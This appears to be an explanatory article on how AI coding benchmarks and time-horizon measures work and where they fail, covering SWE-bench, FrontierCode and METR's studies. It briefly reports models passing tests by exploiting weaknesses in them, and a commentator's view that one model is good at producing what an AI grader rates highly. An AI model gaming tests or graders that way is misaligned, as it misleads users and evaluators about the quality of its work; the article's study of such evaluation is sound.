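Such tests may be more common than either figure suggests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, reviewed 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found that in many cases the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task asks for a way to register on a discussion forum with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. The post also describes a test that correct code fails. In the project flipt, the operator "is not one of" mistakenly did the same thing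 as "is one of", and the benchmark uses tests from before developers fixed this, so an agent that builds the operator correctly fails.

Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, also audited SWE-Bench Pro in 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random tasks from each benchmark, and a language model judged whether each patch solved the problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, the tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

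These percentages appear to be shares of all attempts, so they are not values for a and r. If so, the tests in SWE-Bench Pro understated the models' success rate by about 15 percentage points. The comparison with DeepSWE needs more caution because Datacurve was assessing its own product and relied on a language model to judge each patch.

### How many passing solutions are wrong

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about both benchmarks. It examined only patches that had passed. For each one, an AI agent listed the requirements in the task description, looked for any that the patch might violate and wrote new tests for them. A new test counted against the patch only if the reference solution passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour being tested.

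By this standard, 7.6% of passing attempts were wrong on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. Correcting for these errors would lower the overall pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro from 51.4% to 36.4%. But the procedure can only lower a score, because it does not include a check for correct solutions that failed. Datacurve's audit covered both kinds of error, which explains part of the disagreement over SWE-Bench Pro.

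It doesn't explain the results for DeepSWE. Yao and colleagues found that about 20% of all attempts were wrongly accepted, while Datacurve found 0.3%. Much of this gap may come from different definitions of "wrong". One DeepSWE task asks for a programming language to support list operations that run backwards. A patch that passed the tests handled ordinary cases but failed when a program assigned a list to its own reversed positions. A search for any violation will count that patch as a failure, but someone asked whether it solves the problem might reasonably say yes and report a minor bug.

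The share of passing attempts that are wrong also differs from a, the share of wrong attempts that pass. On SWE-bench Verified, 805 of 1,000 attempts passed, and Yao and colleagues rejected 61 of them. If all 195 failed attempts were wrong, the tests passed 61 of 256 wrong attempts, so a is about 24%. The same calculation gives 24% for SWE-Bench Pro and 27% for DeepSWE. The tests may therefore be about equally lenient on all three benchmarks. A smaller share of passing attempts are wrong on SWE-bench Verified mainly because the model tested there was wrong less often.

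Estimates of how many passing patches are incorrect still vary for SWE-bench Verified. *What's in a Benchmark?* cites a study by Wang and colleagues that found 7.8% of passing patches from three systems to be incorrect, close to the 7.6% from *TestJack*. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests rejected 19.78% of passing patches (2,184 of 11,041). They collected patches from different agents and used the reference solution to guide their new tests. Yao and colleagues object that tests built this way can penalise choices that the description leaves open. Yu and colleagues found and corrected this fault in their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks, but some cases could remain. The lower figures seem better supported, though they come from fewer systems.

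All of these estimates concern whether the code does what the task asked. Maintainers also reject working patches for other reasons, and no estimate of a accounts for those reasons.

### Repairs and their costs

Better tests are the most direct remedy, and language models can now write them cheaply. Yu and colleagues had a model produce plausible but faulty patches and then write tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at $4.98 per task, but people had to inspect all 500 to find the new tests that were too strict.

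Loosening a test can make it accept incorrect code. After one of Aggarwal and Hu's repairs, a test that had expected a particular file path accepted any absolute path containing "pylint", including wrong ones. Their automatic checks could not detect this, because the reference solution passed the looser test and the original buggy code still failed it.

Auditors can instead check each passing attempt, but they have to repeat the work for every new model. Yao and colleagues reduced the cost by auditing a few attempts per task and running the resulting tests on all the others. This cost $4,037 for DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, while the full audit cost roughly $26,000, or about $9 per passing attempt. The cheaper method found 72% of the faulty attempts that the full audit had found, but only about half of the attempts it rejected were also faulty according to the full audit.

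A model can also pass the tests by exploiting a weakness in them rather than by doing the task, so Yao and colleagues' audit agent checks each patch for signs of this.

Writing new tasks can prevent contamination. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve's programmers wrote the DeepSWE tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the real projects, so a model can't have learned them from a project's public history. They also wrote the tests by hand to check what the software does, however its code is written. Every task takes skilled labour, and DeepSWE has only about a twentieth as many tasks as SWE-bench. The results from *TestJack* suggest that even carefully written tests can miss a good deal.

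The protection may not last, since tasks and solutions can end up in training data once someone publishes them. OpenAI recommends password-protecting published datasets and filtering training data more carefully. Replacing the tasks regularly would also help, but scores on a new set are not directly comparable with scores on the old one.

Private tasks stay uncontaminated for longer, but outsiders can't check them for faults, as Berndt and colleagues found with FrontierCode. OpenAI favours private tasks and gives the GDPval benchmark as an example. Professionals write its tasks in private, and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources.

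Repairing an old benchmark can also leave little room to measure further improvement. Claude Opus 5 solved nearly every task in Dan and colleagues' repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

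## What experienced reviewers accept

A maintainer who merges a patch becomes responsible for the code, so a review covers more than whether the patch works today. Reviewers consider its scope, because a bug fix that also reorganises unrelated files takes longer to check and may break something. They consider whether other programmers will understand the code and whether it follows the project's conventions, such as calling an existing helper function instead of duplicating it. They also look for side effects in parts of the project that no test covers.

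*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a patch that works but fails on such grounds. A C++ project printed warnings from many places in its code, and the task was to send them all through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, so a test of the program's current output can't detect the problem. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

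### METR's study with project maintainers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how many patches that pass the tests would also pass a review. In a study published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

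The maintainers reviewed patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, in a private copy of each project restored to its state at the time of the issue. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason for doing so. They also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how far the patch had come towards something they could merge.

The researchers mixed in 47 patches written by human programmers, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They may still have recognised a few, because their own project had merged them or because AI-written code often has a distinctive style.

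For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the automated tests, and the researchers counted every other patch as a rejection. The researchers checked this shortcut on 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. These patches presumably make up the rest of the 296, since the counts for the five models add up to 265 that passed. But the researchers did not choose the failed patches at random, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that were too strict, so the shortcut could make the maintainers look slightly harsher than they were.

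### Adjusting for strict or inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers disagree about code, and a project's standards can change over time. Most of the disagreement seems to concern finishing touches, since the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% ready to merge on average.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

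$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{raw acceptance rate}}{0.68}$$

A model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%, which means maintainers accepted its work half as often as they accepted human patches. Test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

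Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. According to the study's summary, roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged even after the adjustment, but the share calculated from these averages is closer to two-fifths.

The adjustment depends on only 47 human patches, and the published error margins leave out the uncertainty from this small sample. The true acceptance rate for human patches could be between about 54% and 80%, by a standard formula for proportions. The gap would be about 15 points at 54% and 29 points at 80%. It is large in both cases, but the reported 24.2 points is more precise than the data can support.

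Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that reviewers' inconsistency affects human and AI patches in the same proportion. That assumption could be wrong if maintainers recognised some human patches and were lenient with them. The true baseline would then be below 68%, and the gap would be smaller than reported.

The gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so pytest's larger gap could reflect either stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

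### Why maintainers rejected patches

When the maintainers rejected a patch, they chose among three main reasons: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or it worked but was poorly written, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's standards. The first two reasons mostly reflect gaps in the tests, and the third covers qualities that tests don't usually measure.

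The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had far more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests and still failed in their core function. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate. Its main improvement was that many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

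Some rejected patches were nearly good enough. When METR counted a patch as successful if its reviewer considered it more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. About a third of the gap therefore seems to be near misses, which a short round of corrections might have fixed.

The study also found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, the difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at release are included. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. The researchers call this weak evidence, and it gives little reason to believe that mergeable work is improving more slowly than test scores.

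### One attempt, with no feedback

Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments. Human contributors normally revise their patches after getting comments, and the 47 human patches were the final versions that projects merged. As METR points out, the study therefore doesn't compare people and models under equal conditions.

The reviews also differed from normal ones because the maintainers had no continuous integration, the system that automatically runs tests and style checks on every proposed change. In a real project, an agent could read the results of those checks and correct many faults before anyone reviewed its work, which would probably narrow the gap. However, the agents benefited from another difference, because the researchers asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, although many projects require tests with every fix.

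The tasks were small (the human patches changed about 17 lines on average), and all the agents used the same harness. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The best score on the benchmark has since risen to 97%, so nearly all remaining failures under the merge standard would now be rejections by reviewers. The study can't show how many patches reviewers would reject.

METR says it has not found a fundamental limit on what models can do. It thinks better prompts and a better setup would probably fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. It also accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models. It claims that someone who takes a score of 60% to mean that an agent can resolve 60% of real issues will probably overestimate how useful the agent is without human feedback.

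### FrontierCode: a benchmark built on the merge standard

Having maintainers review every patch is slow and has to be repeated for each new model. FrontierCode avoids this by having maintainers write down their standards in advance. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, published the first version in June 2026. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, which come from 36 projects, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

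An agent receives a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The grader then applies several kinds of checks.

| What the grader checks | How it does so |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | It adds tests to the project and runs them. On complex tasks, a model first adapts the tests to the agent's solution |
| Existing features, build and formatting | It runs commands that must finish without an error |
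| The agent's own tests | It runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope | It limits which files and how many lines may change, and a model sometimes checks where the changes fall within a file |
| Code quality | A model reads the changes and scores them against written instructions |

For each criterion, the maintainer decides whether a failure would block a merge. Blocking criteria, or blockers, include correctness but can also cover performance, scope or design. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, for example, one blocker requires all of a long warning to go through the new function. Non-blocking criteria, such as readability, still affect the score.

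Because a failed blocker reduces a solution's score to zero, a model's average score depends on two quantities. If P is the share of attempts that pass every blocker and Q is the average share of points those attempts earn, then

$$\text{score} = P \times Q.$$

Since Q can't be more than 100%, the pass rate must be at least as high as the score, so a score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of attempts passed every blocker. If those attempts earned 80% of the points on average, the pass rate would be about 61%. The share of attempts that met every criterion can't be higher than 49.1%.

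The first results partly test METR's view that better prompts would fix many quality problems. The agents had the projects' style guidelines, and the best model in these results, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Guidelines alone were not enough on those tasks, but Lu and colleagues did not run the same tasks without them, so the results don't show how much they helped. The Decoder reports that a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, reached 29.3% in the same month, which it compares with Opus 4.8's 13.4%.

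Version 1.1 tightened the rules on internet access. Agents may use the internet, but a run scores zero if the agent consults a source that contains the solution (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

### What version 2.0 changed

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on October 27, 2026. The tasks come from 55% more repositories and now include security patches and performance improvements. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the number of blocking criteria rose by 43%.

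Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the instructions don't state but an agent can be expected to work out. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria resemble something OpenAI counted as a flaw in SWE-Bench Pro, where some tests required behaviour that an agent couldn't reasonably infer from the instructions. The criteria are valid only if the maintainers correctly judged what a competent contributor would infer, and someone who has worked on a project for years may overestimate what is obvious to a newcomer.

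The new version separates models more clearly. The table gives each model's score at its best reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
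| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The range from best to worst grew from under 11 points to almost 28. A wider range makes it easier to rank models, but the range would also widen if the new criteria rewarded something other than mergeable code.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 32.4%, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol about a week later. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that the two scored within half a point of each other on FrontierCode 2.0, although Sol cost about a fifth as much per task.

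### Would another maintainer agree?

FrontierCode is meant to show whether a maintainer would merge a patch, but maintainers don't always agree. METR's 68% roughly indicates how often a reviewer today repeats a project's earlier decision to merge. It doesn't show how often reviewers repeat a decision to reject, because the sample contained no human patches that projects had rejected. The study also doesn't directly measure agreement between two maintainers, since the two from scikit-learn reviewed different patches.

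FrontierCode tests a maintainer's criteria in several ways. The maintainer tries to get a poor solution past them, and writes a good but unusual solution to see whether it fails. The maintainer also writes four solutions of different quality to confirm that the scores spread out as intended. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task. These checks should remove many obvious faults. But Lu and colleagues don't report how often a second maintainer from the same project would choose the same blockers, which matters because a single blocker can turn a high score into zero.

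They also don't give a score for ordinary human patches, so readers can't adjust the results as METR did. Human patches might well score below 100%. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition explains that its audits often found subtle faults in the merged code, including one security vulnerability. The standard may be stricter than the one maintainers apply in daily work, so a model that scores 49.1% could be closer to ordinary human contributors than it appears.

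More blockers also create more chances for error. Suppose each blocker wrongly fails a good solution 2% of the time, independently of the others. With ten blockers, about 18% of good solutions would score zero. With 43% more blockers, or about 14, 25% would. The real error rates are unknown, but this effect could explain some of the drop in scores between versions 1.1 and 2.0.

### Would the model judge agree with the maintainer?

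Having a model judge quality can change which system appears best. On Senior SWE-Bench, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Fable 5 by 56.8% to 46.5% on basic correctness but trails it by 15.9% to 29.1% once the grade includes taste (Ehrenberg, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*).

FrontierCode uses fixed tests where it can and has a model grade qualities such as readability. This limits the effect of the model's mistakes, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often the model and a maintainer agree. They report 81% fewer grading errors than on other benchmarks, but describe that figure in two different ways. In one place it covers only wrongly accepted solutions and the comparison is with SWE-Bench Pro. In another it also covers wrongly rejected solutions, and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks".

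A direct check of the model judge would be to have it and two maintainers from the same project grade the same patches without seeing each other's verdicts. If the judge agreed with each maintainer about as often as the maintainers agreed with each other, it would be an adequate substitute for a human reviewer on those patches.

The judge would need new checks as models changed, because a model might learn to produce whatever the judge scores well. The commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression of one model, but such a skill could raise the judge's scores without changing maintainers' opinions.

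Models also adapt FrontierCode's correctness tests to an agent's solution, so that a good solution doesn't fail just because it names a function differently than the test expects. But Aggarwal and Hu found that a model can loosen a test so far that wrong code passes, and the same could happen in FrontierCode.

### The developer's commercial interest

Cognition trains its own models for software engineering, so it grades its competitors. It also has business ties to the two companies at the top of its table. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) is a promotional article about Cognition's use of Claude models in Devin, and OpenAI quoted Cognition's head of research when launching GPT-6 Astra.

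These interests don't all favour the same result. A company that sells coding agents might want its own models to rank highly, or its suppliers' models to look capable. The published scores show no clear sign of self-promotion. SWE-2, whose name suggests it is the successor to Cognition's SWE-1.6, fell from third of the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

Cognition reports each model at whichever reasoning setting scored best, which slightly favours models with more settings. The models also run in different harnesses, including Devin, so the scores reflect the model and harness together. When the benchmark first appeared, the newsletter Latent Space noted public questions about how much the results vary and whether others could reproduce them. Cognition has opened the evaluation to other model developers but keeps the tasks private, so an independent team would need Cognition's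 permission to have other maintainers regrade a sample of the patches.

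## Converting pass rates into human working time

A score depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2's 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 may therefore reflect more skill than Claude Opus 5's 97% on SWE-bench Verified, but the two percentages alone aren't enough to tell. Statisticians deal with this by estimating ability and difficulty separately. METR also measures difficulty by the time a person would need, so a model's grade is a length of time, in minutes or hours.

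### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing. It assumes that the chance of success depends on the gap between the ability θ of whoever attempts a task and the difficulty b of the task:

$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The slope a sets how quickly the chance of success changes with the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. With a = 1, a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three.

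Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so a computer program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, because a model that has taken two benchmarks links them. Suppose model X scores 88% on benchmark A and 50% on benchmark B, which makes B two units harder than A. Model Y has taken only B and scored 27%, so it is one unit less able than X, and the method predicts that it would score 73% on A.

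The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI works this way, but with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161. The index measures general capability rather than coding skill in particular, and its points have no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as a trade-off, since an index that isn't tied to an outside unit can combine many benchmarks but is harder to interpret.

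Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduces the Anthropic ECI, the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic warns against comparing its figures with Epoch AI's because only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results with the public ones.

Anthropic built the index to check whether its models were improving faster than before. It divided the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate and got a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it split the record. METR later studied the same question inside the company and, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.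 Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Saying "twice as fast" also assumes that one point is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In the logistic model, equal steps in ability multiply the odds of passing a given task by the same factor, but they may not be equally hard to achieve or equally useful.

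### When too few tasks are hard enough

The logistic curve flattens towards the top, where a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in pass rate. The information that one attempt gives about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing. This is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time and about 0.01 for a task it passes 99% of the time, so it takes about 25 of the easier tasks to measure ability as precisely as one of the harder tasks.

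The uncertainty is also greater above a model's score than below it. A model that passes nearly every task must be capable, but its results put no firm upper limit on its ability. In Epoch AI's data, the margin of error for GPT-4o runs from 2.2 points below its score to 4.0 points above. For Claude Fable 5, it runs from 2.8 points below to 8.2 above, so most of the increase over GPT-4o is on the upper side.

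Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks in its index were too easy for the model, which left a wide margin of error. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks an even greater source of uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to the model's strengths.

### Human time as the measure of difficulty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, kept the logistic curve but replaced the estimated difficulty with the time that people need. For METR, they used

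$$P(\text{success}) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where t is the human time for a task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, it treats every doubling alike. A task of ten hours is harder than one of five hours by the same amount as a ten-minute task is harder than a five-minute one.

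The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the tasks. The 2025 study had 170, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one that takes about three seconds, the person or model picks out which of four files is a shell script. In another, which takes eight hours, they speed up a program for testing trading strategies.
2. Recruit people and time them. METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from leading universities. They got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and worked as fast as they could. The study used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.
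3. Combine the times. The researchers took the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. For times of 30 and 120 minutes, it is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. For 21 tasks that nobody had timed, the researchers estimated the length themselves.
4. Run the model. Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic grader marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task had a continuous score, the pass mark was roughly what people had achieved.
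5. Fit the curve and find the task length at which it crosses 50%.

Models succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months.

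### A worked example

Suppose the fitted curve for a model is

$$P = \text{logistic}\big(0.6 \times (\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad h = 60 \text{ minutes}.$$

A two-hour task is one doubling longer than the one-hour horizon, so the bracket equals −1 and the chance of success is logistic(−0.6), or about 35%. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the bracket equals 2 and the chance of success is logistic(1.2), or about 77%.

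| Human time for the task | Value in the bracket | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | +2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | +1 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −1 | 35% |
| 8 hours | −3 | 14% |

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The odds at 80% are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, so the 80% horizon is 60 / 2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. The 95% horizon is two minutes. A company could truthfully say this model has a one-hour horizon, but a user who needs it to succeed 80% of the time can rely on it only for tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

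Real curves have a similar shape. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The curve predicts a model's average chance of success on tasks of a given length, but much of the outcome depends on the particular task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its results varied between attempts only on the remaining third.

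### Difficulty is not running time

A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long a person would need to do it, regardless of how long the agent takes. METR rejects the common reading that a model with this horizon can work unattended for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours, but by METR's measure the job is weeks long because an engineer would need that much time.

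METR counts a run of a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because many people could solve the problems in parallel. In a long task, as METR defines it, each step depends on earlier ones, as when someone debugs a complex system and every repair exposes another fault.

### Whose hours they are

The people METR timed were new to the code. To find out how much that matters, Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a small number of issues from METR's own repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If those ratios held generally, a one-hour horizon would correspond to between 3 and 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well.

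METR agrees that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, and says readers should think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

Timing only successful attempts probably lowers the estimates, because slower people are less likely to finish. In the two sets that contain the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, so an agent that completes half of its attempts at such tasks may be no less reliable than the people METR hired.

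The tasks are tidier than most real work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. Agents don't have to deal with other people, they seldom have to ration a limited resource, and a single mistake has severe consequences in only a few tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness" and found that, among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

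Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, regards these faults as fatal. He argues that METR relied on contrived tasks and a very small, biased sample of its peers, and that its benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. This is a strong objection to reading the hours literally but a weaker one to the trend, because if every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

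The trend will be wrong if the error in time estimates differs between short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found a likely case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using its annotators' time estimates. The horizon appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Compared with METR's contractors, the annotators underestimated the time needed for the easiest tasks by more than for the others. This lowered the horizons of weaker models and so made progress look faster.

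Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with that time. It hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rises almost steadily. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less progress than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results held out of the fitting better than the straight line did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

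*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Most of that increase falls in the flat stretch, so it probably represents a smaller gain in ability than a later tenfold increase would.

### The limit of METR's tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised set of 228 tasks. It contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. An uneven error is therefore most likely at the long end of the scale, where METR has to place the newest models.

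The revision also showed how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that for one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model changed. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. These shifts are mostly within the published margins of error, but a reader comparing an old horizon with a new one could mistake them for progress.

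| Model | 50% horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the model solves nearly all of the others. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't in order to estimate its ability. Once a model passes some of the hardest tasks, the test no longer gives an upper limit, and the same happens with a capability index.

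In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Such a measurement still shows that a model completes most of METR's tasks, but it can't show whether the model's horizon is 20 hours or 100.

METR published a further update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds far longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgment. In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than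 people at grading philosophical arguments.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes estimating difficulty from models' results instead, as item response theory does, and then matching that difficulty scale to tasks with known human times. The method can then predict how long people would need for the tasks in a new benchmark without hiring anyone to do them. But the predictions depend on the times used for the matching, so the method can't fully make up for a shortage of long tasks with known human times.

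Others estimate horizons from capability indices. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb in which about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Claude Fable 5 scores 11 points above GPT-5, which would make its horizon about 4.6 times as long. The factor ranges from 3.1 to 14 across the margin of error in Fable 5's score. The rule also assumes that a relationship found among older models still holds for newer ones.

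Naam considers such extrapolations far too high for real research work. He estimates that models inside OpenAI complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time, roughly 1/33 of the length the rule implies. He adjusted this figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated at two to four hours and 35% of those estimated at four to eight. Part of the gap between Naam's figure and the rule's probably comes from measuring different people's time, because OpenAI's tasks come from its own researchers' work and METR timed newcomers. But a factor of 33 is larger than the factor of 5 to 18 that Kwa and colleagues found between contractors and maintainers, so messier tasks or a faulty extrapolation probably contributes too.

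### Anthropic's hours-equivalent thresholds

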